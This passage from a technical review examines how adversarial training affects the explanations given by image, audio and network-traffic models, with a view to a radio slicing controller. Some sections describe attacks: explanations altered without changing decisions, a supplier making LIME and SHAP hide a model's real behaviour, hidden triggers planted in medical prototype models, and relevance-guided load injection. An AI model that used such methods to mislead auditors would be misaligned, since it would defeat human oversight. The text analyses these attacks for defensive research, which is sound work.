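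If they are right, robustness and interpretability support each other inside the network, but both require more capacity, because a model that stores fewer features per neuron needs more neurons to do the same work. Reduced superposition would help an engineer interpret one internal number by itself, whereas a sparse gradient helps identify which readings matter. The slicing controller's encoder seems a likely place for features to be packed together, since it compresses 90 readings into nine numbers. Packing helps only when features are usually absent, however. Bitrate and buffer size almost always carry information, whereas bursts and faults are rare, so the rare events may be the ones that share neurons.

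### When a sparse explanation leaves out what the engineer needs

Many of these arguments depend on the assumption that a sparser or cleaner gradient is more interpretable. But an explanation based on such a gradient can be perfectly faithful to the model and still not help an engineer trace a fault.

The adversarially trained detector in the correlated example uses only the buffer. If a burst of traffic over a good radio link causes an overload, the buffer fills, retransmissions stay low, and the detector correctly raises the alarm. Its explanation contains only the buffer, as it would if a weak signal had caused the overload. Both explanations are faithful, because the model uses nothing else, but the engineer needs the retransmission count to decide whether to inspect an antenna or add capacity. Adversarial training removed that count from the model, so no attribution method can recover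 it. A milder form of the problem occurs with images. Human raters in the study by Bhusal and colleagues preferred maps from adversarially trained models to those from ordinary ones, but described them as "sharper but incomplete".

The detector with weights 0.55 and 0.50 does distinguish a weak signal from a burst. When each weight is multiplied by its reading, both counters contribute if the signal is weak, but only the buffer contributes in a burst. However, the detector's score in the burst is only 55 percent of what an equally full buffer produced in training, so it may miss the overload. The sparse detector does worse if the buffer reading is lost and replaced with a zero, because its score falls to zero while the other detector keeps about 45 percent of its score. Which detector is more robust depends on whether the operator worries more about new traffic or missing reports.

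Sparse explanations are still useful when an engineer has only seconds to check an alarm and 90 readings to look at. The sensible remedy is to show diagnostic counters beside the explanation, including those the model ignores, and to distinguish what the model used from what went wrong in the network.

### Controllers whose actions change their later inputs

None of these results covers a controller in a closed loop. The theorem of Lunk and colleagues averages the gradient penalty over one fixed data distribution, but a slicing controller's data depend partly on its own allocations. If robust training changes those allocations, queues build up differently and the distribution changes. Nobody has shown that training still converges to a policy with small or sparse gradients in this case.

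A queue with a simple control rule shows what a one-step analysis can miss. In each interval, $a$ units of data arrive, and the controller serves $k$ times the buffer level that it reads. If an adversary makes every reading too low by $\epsilon$, the queue follows

$$b_{t+1}=b_t+a-k\,(b_t-\epsilon).$$

The gradient of the controller's action is $k$, so each false reading reduces the service in that interval by $k\epsilon$. The queue settles where $b_{t+1}=b_t$, at $b=a/k+\epsilon$. With $a=0.2$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $k=0.5$, it settles at 0.5, compared with 0.4 without the attack. Halving the gradient to $k=0.25$ halves the immediate loss of service from 0.05 to 0.025, but the queue then settles at 0.9, compared with 0.8 without the attack. The attack still adds 0.1 to the settled queue, and the queue without the attack has doubled, so the flatter response gives worse service over time even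 though it looks more robust at each step.

The reward causes a further difficulty for the sparsity argument. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the long-run reward after action $a$ in state $s$. If a controller can adjust its action continuously and has found the best one, a small change of action has no first-order effect on $Q$. The loss from a misread state then grows with $\epsilon^2$, and the term proportional to $\epsilon\lVert\nabla f\rVert_1$, on which the argument depends, vanishes. The slicing controller, in contrast, assigns whole blocks, so a small perturbation either leaves the allocation unchanged or makes it jump, and gradients describe such jumps poorly.

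A correct explanation of one decision can still mislead when the controller's earlier actions affect its current inputs. If the controller gave the low-latency slice too few blocks two seconds ago, and the slice's buffer is now full as a result, the gradient correctly shows that the full buffer led to the new allocation. To find out why the buffer filled, the engineer would have to trace this back through the network to the earlier action. The theorems and bounds above treat every input as given, so they offer no guarantee for an explanation that includes how earlier actions produced those inputs.

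## Laboratory experiments on image and audio models

Image classifiers are convenient for testing the theory because researchers can train the same network with and without adversarial training, keep everything else the same, and compare the saliency maps. But these models don't control anything, so a decision about one picture doesn't affect the next picture. Neighbouring pixels also measure the same quantity in the same unit, whereas neighbouring entries in a telemetry table may be a bitrate and a buffer size. Laboratory experiments can show that a training method changes explanations, but researchers need to measure the size of the change in a radio controller separately.

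### Three datasets and three ways of training

Bhusal and colleagues published the most complete of these experiments in March 2026. They used three sets of images: FMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNette (larger photographs from ten classes of ImageNet). For each set they trained one network in the ordinary way, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and a smoothing step. On a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel could change by up to 0.1 in FMNIST and CIFAR-10 and by up to 1/255 in ImageNette.

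| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST, unaltered images | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| FMNIST, attacked images | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered images | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, attacked images | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| ImageNette, unaltered images | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, attacked images | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |

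On FMNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the networks much more robust but roughly doubled their errors on unaltered images. The ImageNette network lost more accuracy and gained little robustness, even though its adversary could change each pixel only about 1/25 as much. The explanations obtained from this network are therefore weak evidence about robust models.

The comparison of explanations used 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly. This makes the comparison fair, because differences between the maps can't come from different decisions. But it also excludes every mistake, and engineers usually want an explanation when a model gets something wrong.

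### The metrics and the results

The measure of sparsity is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. With the absolute attribution scores sorted from smallest, $\phi_{(1)}$, to largest, $\phi_{(d)}$, it is

$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{\phi_{(k)}}{\lVert\phi\rVert_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}.$$

The index is 0 when all scores are equal and $1-1/d$ when only one is non-zero. The overload detector from the theory, with weights of 2.0, 0.3 and −0.3, has an index of 0.44. Dropping the two small weights raises it to 0.67, the maximum for three inputs. Because the maximum depends on the number of inputs, values aren't comparable between explanations with very different numbers of inputs.

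For input-side stability, Bhusal and colleagues added random noise that left the predicted class unchanged, and compared the maps before and after with the structural similarity index (SSIM). For the same small window in two maps $a$ and $b$, the index is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole map is the average over windows, and identical maps score 1.

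For output-side stability they used relative output stability, in which a lower value is better:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\lVert\dfrac{\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')}{\Phi(x)}\right\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

Here $z$ is the list of output scores, one per class, and $x'$ ranges over slightly altered inputs with the same predicted class. The numerator divides by $\Phi(x)$ separately for each pixel, so it measures proportional change. The floor $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero when the outputs don't change.

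The faithfulness test, called ROAD, removes the pixels that the map ranks highest and fills each gap with a noisy average of the surrounding pixels, so that the image stays closer to a realistic one than if the gap were black. The score is the average fall in the model's output over $L$ steps of removal,

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image without its $k$ most important pixels. A larger fall suggests that the map found pixels on which the model relied.

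Each cell in the next table gives the values for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order.

| Dataset and explanation | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Relative output stability (lower is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST, gradient | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 | 0.22, 0.21, 0.23 |
| FMNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77, 0.83, 0.82 | 7.26, 9.19, 8.56 | 0.32, 0.31, 0.28 |
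| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 | 0.20, 0.23, 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.61, 0.71, 0.71 | 4.25, 4.48, 4.36 | 0.42, 0.49, 0.49 |
| ImageNette, gradient | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.19 |
| ImageNette, integrated gradients | 0.63, 0.66, 0.67 | 5.56, 5.60, 5.57 | 0.33, 0.40, 0.38 |

As the $\ell_1$ argument predicts, adversarial training made the maps sparser in all six comparisons, and by a wide margin for gradients on FMNIST and CIFAR-10. Input-side stability also improved on every dataset, and smoothing improved it further. Output-side stability got worse in all six comparisons, though by less than 1 percent for integrated gradients on ImageNette.

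Faithfulness rose in three comparisons, stayed level in one and fell slightly in two. These numbers are hard to compare across models because a model that reacts strongly to any missing pixels will score well even with a mediocre map. Removing the same number of pixels at random would show how much of the score comes from that general sensitivity.

### Is the output-side result an artefact of the ratio?

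Suppose a small alteration changes an ordinary model's explanation by 0.2 and its outputs by 0.5 (these figures are invented). The ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. For a robust model, the explanation and the outputs each change by 0.1, so the ratio is 0.1/0.1 = 1.0. The robust model's score is two and a half times worse, even though its explanation changed half as much. Adversarial training aims to keep outputs steady, so one would expect it to make the denominator smaller.

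The exact definition leaves this possibility open. Its denominator is the raw change in the output scores, and Bhusal and colleagues don't report the numerator and denominator separately. On FMNIST the ratio for gradients rose by 19 percent. If the proportional change in the explanation had stayed the same, a 16 percent smaller change in the outputs would have produced that rise. So the explanations may have become less steady, or they may have become steadier but by less than the outputs did.

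Sparse maps may also raise the ratio, because the numerator divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original score. If a map has two scores of 0.50 that change to 0.49 and 0.51, each score changes by 2 percent and the numerator is 0.028. If a sparse map has scores of 0.99 and 0.01 that change to 0.98 and 0.02, the absolute changes are the same, but the smaller score doubles and the numerator is 1.0, about 35 times as large. Adversarial training creates many such small scores. Sparsity can't be the whole explanation, since it rose almost equally on FMNIST and CIFAR-10 while the output-side score worsened about twice as much on FMNIST.

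SSIM is biased in the opposite direction. A window where both maps are nearly blank scores close to 1, so maps with a few bright pixels in different places can still get a high overall score. Gong observed this with a method that sparsifies maps after training, where SSIM was high even though the most important pixels were different. Part of the apparent trade-off between the two kinds of stability could therefore come from the metrics. The evidence for the improvement on the input side is stronger, because Gong also measured the overlap between the highest-ranked pixels and found that adversarial training increased it when an attacker tried to change the map.

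Output-side stability still matters. If a controller keeps giving the low-latency slice 11 blocks, with almost the same output scores, but the explanation changes from the buffer to the packet count, an engineer will want to know why. But the engineer can't tell from the published ratio whether this has happened or the model's outputs have simply become very steady.

### Smoothing inside the network

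The remedy that Bhusal and colleagues propose acts on the network's feature maps, the grids of intermediate values that a convolutional network computes from an image. After an early layer, they insert a block that averages each value with its neighbours, recombines the averaged grids using learned weights, and adds the result to the original values:

$$A_{\text{new}}=A+\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

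Here $A$ is the set of feature maps, $\mathcal G_\sigma$ is a Gaussian filter over a $3\times3$ window, and the $1\times1$ convolution is the recombination step. The filter smooths abrupt differences between neighbouring values, which should make the gradient vary less from one input to the next. Adding the original values back preserves detail that the model may need.

Adding this block to adversarial training improved output-side stability in all six comparisons and barely changed sparsity. Stability was still worse than under ordinary training in all six. On CIFAR-10, the gradient's score improved only from 2.55 to 2.54. Moving the block to a later layer made the maps slightly sparser and the output-side scores slightly worse.

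Another test casts some doubt on the size of these effects. Bhusal and colleagues tried a mean filter, which weights all nine values equally. The Gaussian filter is nearly the same operation, since its nine weights differ by less than 5 percent according to their formula for its width. Yet the output-side score for integrated gradients on FMNIST was 8.56 with the Gaussian filter and 10.18 with the mean filter. That gap is almost as large as the effect of adversarial training, which raised the score from 7.26 to 9.19. For gradients on ImageNette, the gap between the filters was larger than the effect of adversarial training. Differences between training runs may account for much of these gaps, but the paper reports only one value for each model, with no spread over repeated runs. Such variation could explain many of the output-side differences, but the sparsity results for FMNIST and CIFAR-10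 gradients are too large to be explained this way.

The method also relies on neighbouring values being similar. In telemetry, averaging a bitrate with the packet count in the next column would be meaningless. A designer could instead average the ten successive readings of one KPI, but that would flatten short bursts, which the low-latency slice has to react to.

### What people thought of the maps

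Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each participant rated maps from all three networks for 20 images on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which network had produced each map.

| Average rating | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
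| The map makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When participants saw the three maps side by side, 58 percent chose the smoothed one as the easiest to understand, 27 percent chose the one from plain adversarial training, and 15 percent chose the one from ordinary training. Participants clearly preferred the maps from adversarially trained networks. Smoothing increased perceived sufficiency somewhat but barely increased trust.

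These ratings are opinions about the explanations. Nobody tested whether the maps helped participants predict a decision or catch an error. Participants put more trust in the adversarially trained networks, even though those networks make about twice as many mistakes on unaltered images from these two datasets. Cleaner maps could make an operator's staff more confident without making them better at judging the model.

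### Clearer maps, but which one?

Researchers observed several years ago that robust training gives clearer maps. An early medical example is *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues, 2020). The researchers used 2,400 images to train networks to distinguish three kinds of skin lesion. Maps from the adversarially trained networks concentrated on the lesion and sometimes on its changes of colour, which dermatologists associate with melanoma. The researchers judged the maps by eye because they considered the usual tests, which alter the input, unsuitable for models that have learned to resist alterations. They also showed failures in which the maps highlighted hairs or dark regions, or were noisy.

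In the paper's appendix, which is more useful here than the main result, the map for the same picture changed considerably with the strength of the training. In one case, a weakly trained network highlighted mainly hairs, while more strongly trained ones shifted to the lesion. Very strong training made the maps noisy. The best strength also differed from picture to picture, so an engineer who must choose one strength for a whole model can't get the clearest map for every input. Networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training examples, also produced visibly different maps.

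Gong measured the effect of training strength, using ImageNette and a different network. The experiment included DiffROAR, a score that compares classification accuracy after removing the pixels a map ranks highest with accuracy after removing those it ranks lowest. DiffROAR is related to faithfulness, but a map scores well on it when the pixels it ranks highest are informative about the label.

| Training | Sparsity | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
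|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.5% | 1.81% | 89.0% |
| Adversarial, strength 0.01 | 56.7% | 2.95% | 90.5% |
| Adversarial, strength 0.05 | 62.0% | 2.12% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial, strength 0.10 | 65.5% | 1.97% | 78.9% |

Sparsity kept rising as the robust training got stronger, but the other two measures peaked at the weakest setting. Srinivas and colleagues similarly found, in their work on gradients and realistic data, that too much robust training undid the benefit. A designer who tuned the training for sparsity alone would choose the strongest setting, which produced the worst of the three robust models on both other measures.

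Gong trained pairs of networks with different random seeds and partly different data, and found that adversarial training made their maps more alike. This is compatible with the finding by Margeloiu and colleagues that a lot of variation between training runs can remain after robust training. For an operator that retrains a controller every month, the remaining variation is the practical problem, because engineers who have learned to read one version's explanations may misread the next.

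Gong also used artificial images in which the correct explanation is known. One region of each image shows only where the object is, and another contains the detail that distinguishes the classes. With adversarial training, the maps found 65 percent of the distinguishing region, up from 44 percent. When the test also required the maps to mark the location region, adversarial training lowered recall from 9.9 to 6.4 percent. Gong attributes this to the sparser maps omitting information that matters less. The drop is consistent with the human raters' complaint that the maps were incomplete.

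### Training on the explanation as well

Adversarial training affects explanations only as a side effect. One could instead state what a good explanation looks like and include it in the objective. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, minimise a sum of four losses,

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{egl}}+\lambda_3\mathcal L_{\text{reg}} .$$

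The term $\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}$ regularises the model using blends of training examples. The adversarial term compares an image $x$ with its attacked version $x^{\text{adv}}$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^{\text{adv}})\big)+\lambda_4\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(x^{\text{adv}})\rVert_2$$

The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows with the difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities, and the second grows with the difference between the two explanations. The remaining term, $\mathcal L_{\text{egl}}$, penalises any difference between the explanation and a mask $M(x)$ that marks the relevant part of the image. The explanations are Grad-CAM maps, which are coarse heat maps made by weighting a late layer's feature maps by their influence on the chosen class.

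Chen and colleagues report accuracy under attack up to 37 percent higher than competing methods, with 16 percent more training time, on eight datasets with shifts between training and test images. They also report better comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Training rewards the network for producing maps that resemble the mask, so it might learn to produce the right map while basing its decisions on something else. If removing the highlighted region changes the decision, the network is more likely to be relying on that region.

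Gong tried a related idea on photographs of birds, using records of where experts looked as the guide. As the training strength increased, the overlap between the top 5 percent of the network's map and the experts' gaze rose from 33 to 51 percent, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 67.6 to 65.0 percent.

A mask is harder to specify for a slicing controller than for a photo of a bird, which people can simply outline, because there is no agreed list of which of the 90 readings should matter for each allocation. A partial mask is more realistic. For instance, engineers could penalise any influence of a counter they know to be faulty or irrelevant. A complete mask would train the controller to produce the explanations engineers already expect, even when a fault has an unfamiliar cause.

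### Explanations as targets

An attacker may want to change the explanation of a model's decision without changing the decision. Chen and colleagues cite two demonstrations. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou found that alterations too small for people to see could drastically change an image's saliency map while the prediction stayed the same. Slack and colleagues showed that a model's owner can make explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP highlight chosen inputs and hide the model's real behaviour. In a network, the first kind of manipulation could send an engineer to the wrong base station after a correct alarm. The second could mislead an operator that buys a controller and relies on explanations to audit it.

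Robust training helps protect the maps against direct attacks. In Gong's experiments, weak attacks changed the maps of ordinary networks, even after averaging to remove noise. The maps of adversarially trained networks held up much better. Robust training can't help against a dishonest supplier, because the supplier controls the training.

Chen and colleagues point out that a network's map can be very stable under attack and still point to a misleading region. For example, a picture's watermark may be the easiest feature for a model to rely on and for a map to highlight consistently. The equivalent in telemetry might be a counter that happened to track overload in the training data.

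### Certified explanations and their cost

An explanation that withstands known attacks might still be changed by a stronger one. A certified explanation has a proven limit on how much any alteration of a given size to the input can change it. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) develops such certificates for saliency maps by averaging over random noise.

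The principle is simple. Suppose each attribution score lies between 0 and 1, and replace the explanation with its average over many noisy copies of the input, $\bar\Phi(x)=\mathbb E[\Phi(x+\sigma z)]$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. Two inputs that are close together have noisy copies that are largely interchangeable, so their averages can't differ much. If the Euclidean distance between the inputs is $r$, then for every input $i$

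$$|\bar\Phi_i(x')-\bar\Phi_i(x)|\le\frac{r}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and $r=0.01$, no score can change by more than 0.04. If the buffer's score exceeds the packet count's by more than 0.08, no alteration of that size can reverse their order. Software has to estimate the average from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated high probability.

The bound holds for any model and any explanation with scores in that range, however erratic, so an average can be stable because it has removed information about what the model does. In the theory section's example of an unstable explanation, $f(x)=1+0.01\sin(100x)$, averaging over noise with $\sigma=0.03$ shrinks the gradient from $\cos(100x)$ to $0.011\cos(100x)$. An engineer would see an almost constant explanation near zero for a model whose true local sensitivity is often close to 1.

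Tan and Tian's *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general argument that a robust model can have robust explanations without losing faithfulness, because an explanation's robustness depends on the model's. If the model isn't robust, smoothing makes its explanations steadier but can make them less faithful. Tan and Tian proved this trade-off for SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy inputs.

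One way around the trade-off between steady and faithful explanations is to average the model's outputs as well as its gradients. The averaged gradient is the exact gradient of the averaged model, so the steady explanation is also faithful if the averaged model makes the decisions. However, that model may react too little to real changes. In telemetry, Gaussian noise also gives some empty queues negative lengths, so the average includes the model's response to impossible readings.

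### Models with a readable layer

The explanations so far describe models that people can't read, but other research builds a readable layer into the network. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts and then computes its decision from those alone, usually with a simple weighted sum. A prototype model compares parts of the input with stored parts of training examples. Both are less transparent than a readable controller, because the network that computes the concepts or similarities is as opaque as any other.

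In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) tested a concept model that rates the emotions in film music. It predicts seven musical qualities, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and derives eight emotion ratings from them. They compared it with an ordinary network and with a control that has the same seven-value layer but no musical labels for it. They trained both of these normally and adversarially, and repeated every training ten times. Small alterations to the audio raised the errors of the two normally trained networks far more than those of the concept model, which was about as robust as the adversarially trained networks. On unaltered music, the concept model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with people's, compared with 0.73 for the normally trained ordinary network and 0.66 to 0.67 for the adversarially trained networks. Interpretability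 therefore reduced accuracy here about as much as adversarial training did, and took less computation.

The control rules out the network's architecture as the cause, but not the training data. The black-box models learned from 360 film excerpts, while the concept model also learned from about 5,000 excerpts with ratings of musical qualities. More varied training data might make any model more robust, whether or not people can interpret its labels. The adversarial training used for comparison was also mild, since it included attacked music only in every fifth pass through the data. The statistical test also seems to treat results from ten training runs, all evaluated on the same 36 or so test excerpts, as 360 independent cases, which overstates its certainty.

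Prototype models classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored parts of other images. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) took prototype models that identify bird species and replaced the stored bird parts with pieces of cars. After some retraining, one model still identified 85.7 percent of the birds correctly, down from 87.2 percent, though the smallest model lost nearly 7 percentage points. In another model's explanation, the strongest reason for one identification was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car headlight. If a model works almost as well with absurd prototypes, sensible-looking ones are poor evidence that it reasons as a person would. The researchers suspect that people accept such explanations because they look for a resemblance and find one.

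They also showed that someone who can influence the training of a medical prototype model can plant a hidden trigger, a small mark that reverses the diagnosis, and keep it out of the explanation. In skin-lesion models, the trigger worked on 82 to 88 percent of images for two of the networks they tested. Separately, with no attacker involved, medical models that should have declined to judge unfamiliar pictures accepted about 65 percent of bird photographs as normal inputs. This failure under distribution shift is probably more relevant to a communication network whose traffic changes.

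Baniecki and Biecek expect concept models to resist prototype replacement, because human labels fix what each concept means. Sridhar (2026) argues in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* that the concept layer is a weak point. In a model with 312 visual attributes and 15 bird species, the smallest change in concept scores that altered the decision had an average length of 0.46. This is small, since the scores run from 0 to 1 and the largest possible change has length $\sqrt{312}\approx17.7$. However, 0.46 is a distance between concept scores, and little can be inferred from it alone about how hard it is to produce that change by altering the image.

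Sridhar's defence adds a training term that rewards larger distances to the nearest change of decision. The paper reports that this distance rises from 0.46 to over 4,200, with a loss of at most 2.2 percent in accuracy. The starting value is plausible, but 4,200 can't be a distance between valid concept scores. If the nearest change of decision were more than 17.7 away, every permitted combination of concepts would lead to the same species, and the model couldn't tell 15 species apart.

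The three studies disagree partly because they tested different things.

| Study | What changed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hoedt and colleagues, concept model | The input, slightly, after training | Error in the final emotion ratings |
| Baniecki and Biecek, prototype models | The stored prototypes or the training itself | Accuracy, and whether the explanation gave the change away |
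| Sridhar, concept model | The concept scores | Smallest change that alters the decision |

An intruder who can only falsify telemetry resembles the adversary in the music study. A supplier or a compromised training system resembles the adversary in the prototype study, and good results against the intruder do not show that a system is safe from the supplier. The meaning of the readable layer also matters. Labels tied the musical qualities to human judgements, whereas the prototype models had only their own internal measure of similarity.

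Hoedt and colleagues also did not test the concept layer, which is the part that people read. Suppose a rating of tension is half the dissonance score minus half the melodiousness score. An alteration that raises both scores by 0.2 leaves the rating unchanged, so a test of the rating alone would count the model as perfectly robust. But the explanation has changed, and it may now describe the music incorrectly. A controller that computed its allocations from concepts such as congestion and weak signal could fail in the same way, giving each slice the right number of blocks but explaining the fault incorrectly.

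## Experiments on network traffic data

In image classifiers, adversarial training made explanations sparser and less sensitive to small input changes, with mixed effects on faithfulness. Its effects are less clear in models that read network measurements. Traffic counters are often strongly correlated. For example, a flow (the packets of one connection) with more packets usually has more bytes. Two models can therefore make nearly the same decisions from different counters, and their explanations will differ even if both are faithful. As Fiandrino and colleagues pointed out in 2022, blanking readings disrupts their order in time, and people can't judge a row of counters by eye. Protocols also rule out many combinations of values.

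Recorded traffic is closer to an operator's problem than photographs are, but a model's output can't change the recording. If a forecasting model predicts too little load, the next recorded value stays the same, whereas a controller's mistake would change the queue it reads next. Sanon, Sant and Schotten add in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G* that simulated and experimental data often lack the complexity and randomness of real mobile networks.

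### Which altered inputs could occur

Let $V$ be the set of measurements that a real network could produce. Besides ruling out negative traffic loads, validity requires packet counts to agree with byte counts. An IPv4 packet has a header of at least 20 bytes, and many networks limit packets to 1,500 bytes, so on such a network a counter that includes headers must show between 2,000 and 150,000 bytes for 100 packets. An attack restricted to valid inputs solves

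$$\max_{\delta}\ L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon\ \text{ and }\ x+\delta\in V .$$

The limit $\epsilon$ alone doesn't enforce the second condition. If a flow has 100 packets and 2,100 bytes, raising the byte count by 10 percent meets the condition, but lowering it by 10 percent leaves 1,890 bytes, too few for the packet headers.

In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) sort the rules for flow records into four families.

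| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain | Durations and packet counts are not negative, and the protocol field holds one of the permitted protocols |
| Order | The largest packet is at least as long as the mean, and the mean at least as long as the smallest |
| Gate | Flags that exist only in TCP are zero if the protocol is not TCP |
| Derived | A field for the range of packet lengths equals the largest minus the smallest |

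They also distinguish three standards of validity. A record is rule-valid if it breaks none of the stated rules. It is support-consistent if it also looks plausible next to observed traffic, and reconstructable if some real sequence of packets would produce it. A flow of 100 packets of exactly 20 bytes each passes the byte rule above, but an engineer would rarely see one. El-Mahmoud and colleagues test only for rule validity.

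An attacker may still be unable to produce a valid input, since adding load to a cell takes only a few phones but removing it requires jamming. If few inputs are adversarial, a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy may not be worthwhile. Sanon and colleagues cite a calculation by Raff and colleagues for a model that is 95 percent accurate on ordinary inputs when 1 percent of its inputs are adversarial. A robust replacement must be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worthwhile, because the ordinary model would have that overall accuracy (99 percent of 95 percent) even if every attack succeeded. The robust image networks lost ten points or more, far outside this margin. However, the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and Sanon and colleagues accept that robustness can be worthwhile where an adversarial error does much more damage than an ordinary one.

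### The 2022 forecasting study

Fiandrino and colleagues trained their forecasting model on data from a production 4G network in a large European metropolitan region, whose operator had more than 30 percent of the market. The data covered 11 weeks in autumn 2019, split by base station and by 23 mobile services, with one value every three minutes. The model was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier values. It had 200 memory cells and predicted the next value of the total load from the last 20 values (one hour) or 120 values (six hours). It was trained on the first nine weeks, and its average error over the last two was 15 percent lower than that of a naive forecast that repeats the latest value.

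The researchers then explained the one-hour forecasts with SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation. Both methods gave high scores to the oldest and newest readings and low scores to those in the middle. To find out what was special about the extremes, they converted each window of readings into a picture called a Gramian angular field. One rescales the load to values $\tilde x_i$ between $-1$ and $1$, turns each into an angle $\varphi_i=\arccos\tilde x_i$, and colours the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ according to

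$$G_{ij}=\cos(\varphi_i+\varphi_j).$$

The cell equals 1 if both readings are at the window's minimum or both are at its maximum. Fiandrino and colleagues concluded from the bright corners that the most relevant readings were old ones with very low values and recent ones with very high values.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The picture depends only on the traffic and would look the same for any forecaster. In one window the paper prints, the load climbs from about 60 to 72 MB per minute, so the oldest readings are also nearly the lowest and the newest nearly the highest. Such a window can't show whether the model responds to a reading's age or to its level. Agreement between SHAP and relevance propagation is weak support for either method, because the study includes no deletion test or other measure of faithfulness, and no attack.

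The timings are more useful. On four machines, relevance propagation took 1.4 to 4.4 seconds with one hour of history and 6 to 15 seconds with six hours. SHAP took 6 to 12 seconds with one hour and 32 to 62 seconds with six, so its running time rose about fivefold when the history became six times longer. The paper doesn't state how many forecasts a run explained, so these times can't be compared with a controller's decision interval.

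### Explanations as a guide to weak points

A year later, several of the same researchers tried using explanations to find inputs on which a model fails, which the 2022 paper had only suggested. In *Spotting Deep Neural Network Vulnerabilities in Mobile Traffic Forecasting*, Moghadas, Fiandrino and colleagues (2023) worked with traffic from Milan and a European metropolitan area. They divided each area into a grid and trained 1,764 small models. Each model predicted the load or the required capacity of one cell from the last three snapshots of the 5 × 5 block of cells around it, taken ten minutes apart.

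Their tool, DeExp, computes relevance propagation scores for all 25 cells in every snapshot. It then combines each cell's scores into one, giving less weight to older snapshots. The scores changed over time and did not simply follow traffic volume, so an attacker couldn't find the most relevant cell just by looking for the busiest.

Moghadas and colleagues restricted their attacks to adding load. They modified the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version by setting the perturbation to zero wherever it would have reduced traffic. These attacks spread the extra load over the grid. For comparison, the researchers added the same total load to a single cell, either the one with the highest relevance score or the one with the lowest.

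Which attack did the most damage depended on what the model was for. One forecaster set aside capacity, and its designers treated a shortage as worse than an excess. The gradient attacks mostly made it reserve too much. The one-cell attack, which adds load to the most relevant cell, often made it reserve too little, which would violate the operator's service agreements. The other forecaster predicted traffic, and there the gradient attacks always caused the largest error. The paper's claim that the one-cell attack does the most damage to all types of predictor therefore conflicts with its own results, although it holds for shortages in the capacity forecaster.

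In both forecasters, attacking the least relevant cell did less damage than attacking the most relevant one, which suggests that the relevance scores contain information about weak points. Attacking the busiest cell or a random one would have shown how much the explanation improves on a simple guess. Concentrating the load on one cell also changes the attack. A budget meant for 25 cells may exceed what one base station can carry, so adding only load is necessary for a valid attack but not sufficient.

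The attack by Moghadas and colleagues depends on the model's weights, although they describe it as ignoring them. An attacker would need the weights to compute the relevance scores and choose the cell, even if the injection itself needs no further calculation. An operator already has access to the weights, so the method offers an easy way to list base stations whose readings deserve a plausibility check. Moghadas and colleagues call for countermeasures of this kind but didn't test one.

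### When explanations depend on impossible traffic

Whether inputs represent possible traffic also matters when there is no attack. LIME and SHAP query the model on altered inputs, so their explanations can depend on its output for traffic that could never exist.

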